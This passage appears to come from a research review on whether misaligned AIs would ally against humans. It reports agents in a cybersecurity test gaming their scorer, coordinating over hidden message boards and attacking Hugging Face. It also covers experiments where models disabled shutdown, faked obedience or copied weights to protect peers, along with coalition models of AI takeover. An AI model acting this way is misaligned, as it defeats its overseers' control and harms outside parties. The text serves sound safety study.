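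similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right or both will be wrong on 82% of the questions. If this actually happens on 91% of them, the models exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity score is 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by including the probability each model gave to each answer.

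One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models with extra training in following instructions, which doesn't fit the expectation that later training makes models more varied. The study does not establish what causes the trend.

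Models also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark the answers of others without an answer key, and all nine did this, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A large model made by the Chinese company Alibaba judged a smaller model from the same family to be right 71% of the time and a Meta model 67% of the time. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, the Meta model scored 51% and the smaller Alibaba model 41%.

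Shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In a newer test of 15 models, reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Someone who relied on the group would have needed to know which model to believe. The same problem arises in the bottom row of the five-system example, where an aligned AI outvoted four to one can help humans only if they can tell it is the aligned one.

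Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, so part of the agreement was justified. But if 20 AI guards each examined the most suspicious quarter of events, they could similarly leave a large share of events that none of them examined, and an attacker would only have to find that gap once.

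These studies probably overstate how alike the models are. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people fall for them too. If the answer key has mistakes, two excellent models will both give the correct answer and the researchers will count it as a shared error. This would affect the best models most, because they make few real mistakes. The results are good evidence that buying models from several companies doesn't make their errors independent. They are only weak evidence about the models' goals, because models can share a false belief about chemistry or contract law without sharing the goal of escaping human control.

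### Traits that pass from one model to another

Models could also become alike by learning from each other. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated and extended the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They throw away any answer that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when the researchers ask for its favourite animal, it may be much more likely to say a cat.

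If misaligned goals could spread this way, a developer who used one model to write training data for the next might pass on a flaw that no human reader could find. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original weights alone, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one version, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same standing instruction as in training, but in 13% without it, not much above the 9% of a model with no special training.

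The teacher and student in this experiment were versions of the same model, so we can't infer much from the result about whether traits can pass between rivals. The LoRA explanation may not cover every case, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models that they trained through the company's own service, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its method. Still, hidden signals in lists of numbers now look like an unreliable way for misalignment to spread, and ordinary imitation is a more likely one. A company that trains its model on a competitor's answers is trying to copy the competitor's visible behaviour, and may copy bad habits too.

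### The Hugging Face incident

Even similar AI systems would have to act together to take over jointly. The most detailed evidence so far that AI agents can act together comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The company meant to keep the agents apart, but many found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. Some later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

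OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the investigation with help from Redwood Research.

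The agents shared a problem. Many of their tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents were impressively organised in places. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the total while it was active, and other agents passed parts of that work further down. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that began with this one. The agents developed rules for reserving shared resources and vetoing each other's plans. At least two made a trade, each agreeing to look after files the other needed.

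The agents' similarity seems to have helped them coordinate. They often understood very short messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two of them apparently independently invented the same kind of personal mailbox, about five hours apart. This is a small, real example of what Ruthenis describes as coordination through similar reasoning.

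The cooperation was also clumsy. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. Another expressed alarm when it found that somebody had changed its work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of time and pressed them to volunteer. Many of the volunteers already expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they were sacrificing less than it might seem. The agent that first proposed one of these risky experiments cancelled its own version shortly before finishing, after deciding that the likely benefit didn't justify the risk to its score.

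When the attack began, 533 agents had already been active on the message board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them joined, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. About 500 of the 1,200 agents never took part, but many of these were probably not on the board at the time, so they shouldn't all count as refusals. In one case quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an agent refused to take part at all because it considered the activity malicious.

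One refusal among hundreds is some evidence that even near-identical systems can behave differently, but it didn't stop the attack. Rival systems do little to restrain an attacker if they only refuse to take part.

The incident is weaker evidence that rival AIs would form an alliance. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. All the agents were trying to pass the same test, and one agent's success did not reduce another's. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all equally, so they had nothing to divide and little reason to cheat one another. One researcher also noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated messages from other agents as legitimate instructions. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

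Another reason for caution is that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, because they were so long. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but they couldn't rule it out. Goel and colleagues' results would lead one to expect an AI to make excuses for related models in this way.

The incident is stronger evidence of correlated misalignment. Wijk and colleagues say that agents from other companies have also set up unauthorised message boards. If they are right, the same unwanted behaviour has appeared in systems from different developers without anyone intending it.

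### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports experiments on whether AI models would disobey humans to protect another AI. It covers eight models from six American and Chinese developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The researchers gave each model a task and information about its past dealings with another AI, but never told it to protect that AI.

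*I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, tells Google's Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. Doing so would shut down another AI.

All eight models sometimes protected the other AI by giving deliberately wrong answers, disabling the shutdown process, pretending to obey, or trying to copy its weights to a different computer. They did this more often for an AI that had been cooperative, with rates as high as 99% in some conditions, but they also did it for AIs they recognised as uncooperative. Models were also more likely to resist their own shutdown when another AI was present.

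A model that won't shut down another AI would be a poor guard, whatever its reason. The results also suggest that models from many developers share a fault that is closer to correlated misalignment than to making the same mistake on an exam.

But the reason matters for predicting an alliance. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers considered several explanations: the models may be imitating people, who often protect their families and even strangers; they may dislike harming any agent; or they may feel what the researchers called "something resembling AI solidarity". Solidarity among AIs would be much more dangerous than a general dislike of causing harm, which might lead a model to protect humans from an AI as readily as it protected an AI from humans.

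The scenarios may also have suggested the behaviour. They share the company name OpenBrain with *AI 2027*, and a model trained on that story might have been continuing it. High rates in a short, dramatic test don't show that a model would take the same risk when doing real work. The Hugging Face records are more convincing on this point because the agents there were attacking a real company.

### Telling teamwork from an alliance

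Helping another AI with an immediate task is very different from forming an alliance with a rival. Rivals in an alliance have to divide what they win, often wait for their share, and trust each other to keep the deal. The agents in July faced almost none of these problems, and the models that protected other AIs did not have to share anything with them.

An experiment could separate the two. Suppose researchers put two AI agents in a simulated company, each with a long project of its own. If both break a rule set by their human managers, they get 100 hours of extra computing time, which neither can get alone. The researchers could then change one condition at a time:

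- The partner is a copy of the same model, a different model from the same developer, or a competitor's model.
- The two projects have the same aim, or one can succeed only at the other's expense.
- Both agents can use all 100 hours, or they have to divide them.
- The extra time arrives during the current task, or only after it has ended.

If the agents are only good at teamwork, they should often break the rule when they have the same aim and can both use the time, but rarely when their aims conflict and the reward comes later. If they are allied, agents from competing developers would break the rule together even in the second case, agree on how to divide the time, and keep to that agreement even when one of them could safely take all 100 hours. If copies of the same model did this and competitors' models didn't, similarity would be the main reason for the alliance, and a more varied population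 of AIs would be safer.

The researchers would also need a version in which the partner is a human colleague, because an agent that breaks the rule just as readily with a human is merely easy to persuade. Another useful version would order the agent to delete a person's work instead of shutting down an AI. If the agent resisted both orders equally, the researchers would not need solidarity among AIs to explain the peer-preservation results.

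Present-day models may not have long-term goals of their own, so the researchers might have to train some into them. The experiment would then show whether AIs with such goals can form an alliance, but it wouldn't show how often ordinary training produces those goals. Models might also behave better if they recognised the test. If they failed to cooperate, that would be only mildly reassuring, because more capable models might succeed.

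The records from July could be an easier place to start. The investigators had 1,074 transcripts from the unreleased model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, all from agents that had used the message board. Researchers with access to the transcripts could check whether agents answered requests, shared discoveries and took risks as readily for the other model as for copies of themselves. Both models came from OpenAI and had the same kind of task, so equal treatment wouldn't prove that competitors' AIs would unite. But if the agents favoured their own copies even under those conditions, an alliance between AIs from rival companies would look much less likely.

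## Whether a misaligned AI would bargain with humans or with other AIs

A misaligned AI that can't take over alone needs partners. Even one that favours its own copies might ally with a competitor's AI or a human government if it had no other way to win. It would then risk its partners turning on it afterwards, and humans face the same risk in any deal with an AI.

### Why two strong players might spare a weak one

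*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006; journal version 2008) models this problem for human politics. Each player has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can permanently remove everyone else. The survivors divide the gains in proportion to their power. But no promise is binding, so some survivors can then remove others in the same way.

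Suppose players A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two have more than half of the total power, so they could remove the third. But if B and C removed A, C would have more than half of the remaining power and would remove B. B can foresee this, so it refuses to join C. A refuses to join either of the others for the same reason, so all three survive.

Suppose humans have a power of 3 and two misaligned AIs have powers of 4 and 5. Neither AI cares about humans, but humans are safe as long as the AIs stay separate, because the weaker AI has a reason to refuse to join the stronger one against them. If the AIs merge into one actor with a power of 9, no weaker partner is left to refuse, and humans lose everything.

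The same rules give these results for other invented cases.

| Power of humans | Power of AIs | Who survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 and 5 | Everyone |
| 3 | 9 | The AI |
| 3 | 4 and 4 | Both AIs |
| 3 | 4, 5 and 6 | Humans and the AIs with 4 and 5 |
| 1 | 5, 7 and 9 | All three AIs |
| Two factions, with 1 and 2 | 4 and 5 | Both AIs and the weaker human faction |

Two equally strong AIs can safely remove humans because neither could then remove the other. Adding a third AI with a power of 6 to two AIs with powers of 4 and 5 doesn't endanger humans, because the two weaker AIs would rather share the gains with humans than with a stronger partner. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise find that a ruling group sometimes excludes the most powerful people. They also predict that juntas of three are more common than juntas of two.

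Humans can be too weak to be useful, though. With a power of 1, they can't stop an AI with 7 from removing an AI with 5, so the AIs gain nothing by including them. Humans are also in danger if they are divided. The AIs with 4 and 5 need a third player to restrain the stronger one, and the weaker human faction is just strong enough to do it. A company or a state might accept that role at the expense of everyone else.

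In the model, everyone knows how powerful the others are, and power never changes. But AIs can improve quickly. If the AI with 5 grows to 8, it has more than half of the new total of 15 and can remove both others. The model also leaves out what each side would lose by fighting and assumes that nobody can make credible promises. If AIs could verify each other's promises, as Yudkowsky expects, the AI with 4 could safely help remove humans.

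Better defences can make it safe for AIs to join forces against humans, because the same defences protect the AIs from each other. Suppose defending is easier than attacking, so a group needs 60% of the total power to remove the rest. The AIs with 4 and 5 units of power together have 75%, which is enough to remove humans. Afterwards, the stronger AI has only 56% of the remaining power, so it can't remove its partner. If the threshold were 65%, humans could safely join the AI with 5 units against the AI with 4. Above 75%, nobody could remove anyone.

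### The 2025 debate about deals

The comments on Kokotajlo's July 2025 reply to Buterin include a long argument about whom misaligned AIs would make deals with. Lukas Finnveden, like Yudkowsky, expected several misaligned superintelligences to combine against humanity if no aligned superintelligence existed.

A commenter called GideonF thought it far from obvious that misaligned AIs would ally with each other rather than with humans. One misaligned AI might offer to help humanity defeat two others in return for 80% of the universe's accessible resources, whereas an alliance of all three AIs would give it only a third. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, the deal with humans is better as long as it is at least 42% as likely to succeed as the alliance.

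Thane Ruthenis had argued in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that AIs would negotiate better with each other than with humans. Ruthenis replied that no deal between humans and a superintelligence could be real, because humans couldn't check whether it meant to keep its promise and couldn't force it to. Ruthenis expected it to betray them once they were no longer useful. If humans asked it for tools to verify the deal, it would sabotage the tools. Even a mathematical proof might exploit a bug in the software that checks proofs, or a mistake that people reliably make when reading them.

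This objection is strong when a superintelligence has just defeated all its rivals, as in the case of the player with 3 who helps the player with 5. But it doesn't apply to every deal. An AI that reports a plot in return for a payment does its part first, so it has to trust humans to pay, and they don't have to trust it to do anything later.

Tom Davidson thought humans were in a fairly good position to make deals with misaligned AIs. If even one misaligned faction sides with humans, it can expose all the others. Humans can also make their offers openly, while AIs have to plot in secret, so he didn't expect AIs to find it easier to communicate with each other than with humans.

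Davidson also thought that humans could make more credible promises than an AI planning a takeover. Humans can use courts and contracts that they already want to preserve. The AI would be breaking the law and lying to the people around it, so its partners would have little reason to believe it. Davidson compared this to revolutions, in which the winners often turn on each other after weakening the law that might have restrained them.

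Finnveden supported offering deals to AIs but doubted that such deals would reliably prevent a takeover by AIs that were far smarter than humans, were widely used and sought large amounts of resources. Such AIs would probably find some way to communicate. They also wouldn't need to rely on promises, because they could arrange the takeover so that each kept some bargaining power afterwards. In the coalition model, this would be like two AIs making sure they ended up equally strong.

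He also thought there was less than a 50% chance that humans would credibly offer misaligned AIs a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. He expected people to neglect many other sensible precautions too. Misaligned AIs might also negotiate badly, but developers would keep making them smarter until they negotiated well.

Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to pursue useful deals and that humans might not be. But he pointed out that a few people could make an offer without all of humanity agreeing to it. Finnveden replied that a few people couldn't offer much that an AI could count on, because without a government's support they would struggle to give it legal rights that nobody could take back, or weapons to punish a broken promise.

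### Judging an accusation

Humans might also be unable to tell whether an AI's accusation is true. Suppose a misaligned AI and an aligned one accuse each other, and humans shut down whichever they find less convincing. If the humans judge correctly 60% of the time, the misaligned AI has a 40% chance of getting rid of its main opponent. It might then make an accusation even if nobody offered a reward.

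Davidson asked whether a technique called debate might help. Two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, in the hope that an honest AI can expose a dishonest one. Finnveden expected debate to stop working once AIs became capable enough. An AI may know things that humans can't check. It may also make an argument so long and complicated that even an honest opponent can't find the mistake in it.

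But some evidence is easy to understand. An AI might show that another had tried to copy its weights to an outside computer, or had deliberately given a wrong answer in a safety test. Davidson accepted that a careful AI would avoid plans that leave such evidence, but noted that this would rule out some of its options. An informer is therefore much more useful against a plot that requires simple, visible crimes than against one hidden in the technical details of how to train the next AI.

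Much of the disagreement is about how capable the AIs are. Davidson's argument is stronger for AIs not far above human level, which may need human help and leave evidence that people can follow, while Finnveden's is stronger for AIs that could take over without human help. If both are right, humans would do better to make offers early, while they can still check what the AIs tell them.

### What an AI would accept

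How much humans would have to offer an AI depends on how much it wants. Some AIs might have diminishing returns to resources, meaning that each extra galaxy adds less value than the one before. Davidson stressed that humans wouldn't have to offer such an AI a large share of the future. Finnveden agreed, and suggested that it might be happy with a large bitcoin wallet.

To see how much this matters, suppose an AI can join a plot that has a 50% chance of success and would give it 25% of all resources. If the plot fails, it gets nothing. It could instead report the plot to humans in return for a share *h*. Let *U* be the value it puts on a share, *p* the plot's chance of success, *s* its share if the plot succeeds, and *q* the chance that humans will keep their promise. It reports the plot when

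*q* × *U*(*h*) > *p* × *U*(*s*)

For a hungry AI, *U*(*x*) is *x*. For a modest one, it is *x*/(*x* + 0.001), so the AI is half satisfied with 0.1% of all resources. The table shows the smallest offer that would persuade each.

| Chance that humans keep their promise | Hungry AI | Modest AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 13.9% | 0.12% |
| 60% | 20.8% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 31.3% | No offer is enough |

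If the modest AI completely trusts humans, they can win its cooperation by offering about a hundredth of what a more ambitious AI would require. But if it thinks humans are less likely to keep their promise than the plot is to succeed, a larger offer won't persuade it, because it has little use for more. So when humans bargain with modest AIs, their trustworthiness matters more than their generosity.

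Another problem with large offers, Finnveden noted, is that giving away a large percentage of all future resources would be a serious loss for humanity, even if it prevented a takeover. Humans might promise this under pressure and then change their minds, and an AI that wanted such a large share would expect them to.

### Giving AIs the right to trade

Humans could make their promises to AIs more reliable by writing them into law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs some of the legal rights that companies have.

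They start from the prisoner's dilemma that they think humans and AIs face under current law. In a simple version with invented numbers, peace is worth 3 to each side. If one side attacks first, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other keeps the peace (5 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). So both attack, and both end up worse off than if they had kept the peace.

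*AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the legal protection some animals have, would do little to change this. Such a right gives humans no extra reason to keep the peace, so an AI might expect them to ignore the right whenever they felt threatened. Salib and Goldstein instead want AIs to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them.

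An AI with these rights could sell its work and keep what it earned, and humans would also gain from the trade. Salib and Goldstein expect many small exchanges over a long period to be worth far more to both sides than a war. Economic ties between countries are thought to promote peace for the same reason. If trade adds 3 to the value of peace in the example, peace is worth 6 to each side, which is more than the 5 it would get from attacking first.

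Trade doesn't remove the danger completely, even in this example. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because its payoff is 1 instead of 0. The two sides therefore need to trust each other as well as gain from trade. The proposal also works better for an AI that can expect to keep its property for a long time.

A more serious problem is that humans may have less and less to sell. An AI that is better than humans at everything could still gain by trading with them, since it could spend its time on the work where its advantage is greatest. But it might gain more by taking the land and energy that humans use. If the extra value of trade in the example fell from 3 to 1, peace would be worth 4 and attacking first would again be better.

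Other AIs make the effect of these rights harder to predict. The rights would give each AI more to lose if a rival took over, but they would also let AIs trade with one another through contracts and property. An AI that earned 90% of its income from other AIs would lose only 10% of that income if it lost its human customers. Property rights could also speed up the gradual loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because AIs would own a growing share of the economy.

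These rights seem more useful for AIs that still depend on human courts, customers and power stations than for AIs that could run an economy alone. They would also have to come from governments, which fits Finnveden's doubt about what a few people could offer.

### Why the AIs in Veld's scenario make a deal

Kokotajlo asked Davidson to write a five-page scenario in which deals with AIs help humans keep control. Steven Veld's January 2026 scenario for the AI Futures Project is the most detailed story so far about such bargaining. In it, Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI win three quarters of space. The scenario gives reasons for each choice that readers can check, but it isn't evidence that AIs would behave this way.

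Because OpenBrain leads by only one month, the American government has another good AI to use and can shut down Agent-4 without giving up on advanced AI. But this also makes Agent-4 more desperate. If it escaped by itself, it would have few computers, no excuse if humans caught it, and no powerful allies. Letting Chinese hackers steal its weights solves all three problems.

Some readers asked why DeepCent's AI, which becomes Deep-2 after Agent-4 improves it, didn't try to use the stolen copy of Agent-4 without becoming its partner. Veld replied in the AI Futures Project's comments that Agent-4's weights would be hard to understand, and that copying its abilities directly might alter the Chinese AI's own goals. If the Chinese AI put copies of Agent-4 to work as researchers, they would realise what was happening and do poor work on purpose. Agent-4 can therefore refuse anything less than a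 full partnership.

Readers also asked why Agent-4, which is more capable, doesn't take over the partnership. Veld answered that DeepCent's staff trust their own AI more than an American one, so the Chinese AI could persuade them to shut Agent-4 down. Each AI would like to cooperate for a while and seize power later, but neither can win alone. As in the coalition model, the partnership lasts because neither AI would gain by betraying the other. Veld acknowledged that the Chinese AI would probably have been more cautious and that he might have misjudged which AI had the stronger bargaining position.

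### States as hosts and bargaining chips

Agent-4 then looks for human partners. It tells political leaders in several dozen countries that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It offers them technology to help them keep up and says they can switch it off whenever they like.

The United States makes a rival offer. It sets aside 15% of its AI computing power for countries that let American inspectors check their data centres for Agent-4, and gives its closest allies votes on some major decisions. Many countries accept, but more than a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and start using Agent-4. Agent-4 secretly helps criminals and terrorists, which makes governments more willing to rely on it for policing and defence.

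These countries choose Agent-4 because they fear the United States more. This is plausible, since governments have often accepted help from a dangerous ally against a more familiar enemy. But they never learn about the secret agreement to divide space. Elara-3 later helps to overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, whose leaders realise too late that their AIs have betrayed them. The American government does better because it has a mostly aligned AI that reports the negotiations to it. What happens to human partners without such an AI is close to what Ruthenis would predict.

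### How weaker AIs win three quarters of space

Agent-4 and Deep-2 get 75% of space between them, which looks strange at first because they have only a 10% chance of taking over. If they value space in proportion to its amount, they should accept any share larger than 10%. If the American side valued only space, it should refuse to give up much more than 10%.

Elara-3 and the humans it represents have more to lose from a war than Agent-4 and Deep-2, which expect to become powerless if they do nothing and would risk destruction for a chance at whole galaxies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 want resources so much that they can credibly threaten to fight, which gives them a bargaining advantage. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the Chinese government's trust.

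One reader objected that the misaligned AIs would have to reveal their hidden weapons to make this threat believable. Veld replied that the AIs planned to attack at once if Elara-3 refused, so Elara-3 would have little time to use the information. But this gives people a reason to find such weapons early, since the threat might have been much weaker if the American government had discovered them a month before.

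The deal is also hard to enforce. Making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. Until they are ready, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips. They also watch for secret data centres and laboratories. Veld noted that these measures work only because people had prepared for them, and that the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war. He wrote the version where the deal holds largely because it was easier to work out.

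### The advantages of each kind of AI

Veld concludes from the scenario that having more developers makes both aligned and misaligned AIs more likely to exist, and that much therefore depends on which kind has the advantage when they meet.

He thinks aligned AIs have an advantage because they don't have to lie about their goals, and a false story has gaps that an investigator might find. Aligned AIs can also get help from humans who work out which AIs to trust. In the scenario, this help includes most of OpenBrain's computing power, which lets Elara-3 overtake more capable opponents.

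Misaligned AIs have the advantages that Barten and Martin describe because they can break the law and attack wherever defences are weakest. For example, Agent-4 helps criminals, while Elara-3 wouldn't consider doing so, or would at least ask first.

Some of these advantages last longer than others. The truth may take months to come out, while an attack can succeed in a day, so aligned AIs benefit from slowing a conflict down and misaligned ones benefit from surprise. Veld thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would eventually have won with more time before Elara-3 overtook them, so delay helps the aligned side only if that side keeps improving faster.

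Kokotajlo had not thought carefully about two misaligned AIs cooperating in these circumstances before he read Veld's draft. He liked the analysis, but thought the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have started. Veld is also more optimistic about alignment than most of his colleagues. If Elara-3 had been misaligned too, the three AIs could have divided the Earth as well.

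### Cortés and his allies

Past conquests show how a newcomer can use existing rivalries. Local allies were essential to Cortés's conquest, which Kokotajlo cited in a 2020 essay as a precedent for an AI takeover. He argued that a small force with a moderate advantage in technology and strategy could conquer a much larger society.

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Tlaxcalans, who had long resisted the Aztec Empire, fought him at first and then joined him. By the time he besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had tens of thousands of local allies and fewer than a thousand Spaniards. The Aztecs' enemies could probably have destroyed his force early on, but they saw him as useful against a more familiar threat.

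Their decision made sense if they judged him by the number of soldiers he had. But more Spaniards kept arriving, which changed the balance within the alliance. The coalition model keeps everyone's power fixed, so it leaves out this kind of change. A government that joins forces with an AI could make the same mistake if it looks at what the AI can do today and ignores how fast it is improving.

The comparison has limits. Besides being helped by disease, Cortés could draw on a distant empire that his opponents knew almost nothing about, while a misaligned AI would start inside a society that had built it and could study it. The Tlaxcalans also kept some privileges under Spanish rule that other peoples didn't have, so working with an invader can be the best choice for one group even if it is a disaster for the region.

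### The partitions of Poland

Cortés found allies among the weaker powers, but in the partition of Poland the stronger powers made a deal with each other. In 1772, Russia's gains in its war against the Ottoman Empire alarmed Austria. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which Russia, Austria and Prussia all took land from Poland. The three avoided a war with each other and kept a rough balance of power, while Poland lost almost a third of its territory.

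Poland then tried to play its neighbours off against each other. It allied with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a new constitution in 1791 to strengthen its government. Russia invaded the following year. Prussia refused to help, and in 1793 it joined Russia in taking more Polish land. After a failed uprising, the three powers divided what was left in 1795, and Poland didn't become independent again until 1918.

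The coalition model can explain why the three powers didn't need Poland to keep the peace between them. With strengths of 5, 7 and 9, none could defeat the other two combined, and a country with a strength of 1 made no difference. Humans could be in Poland's position if they faced three or more strong AIs that already balanced one another. Poland's alliance with Prussia also shows the risk of relying on a rival's promise when the rival can gain more by breaking it.

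But rivalry has sometimes protected weak states. The great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, partly because none of them wanted another to control it, and Britain went to war in 1914 after Germany invaded it. So Poland doesn't show that strong powers always divide a weak state, just as the general record of balancing doesn't show that they always unite against a conqueror. Poland was also unusually easy to exploit because, for much of the eighteenth century, its constitution let a single member of parliament block legislation, and foreign governments paid members to do so.

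The states that divided Poland still wanted its people as farmers, taxpayers and soldiers, so most Poles survived the loss of their country. AIs that divided the world might have no such use for humans.
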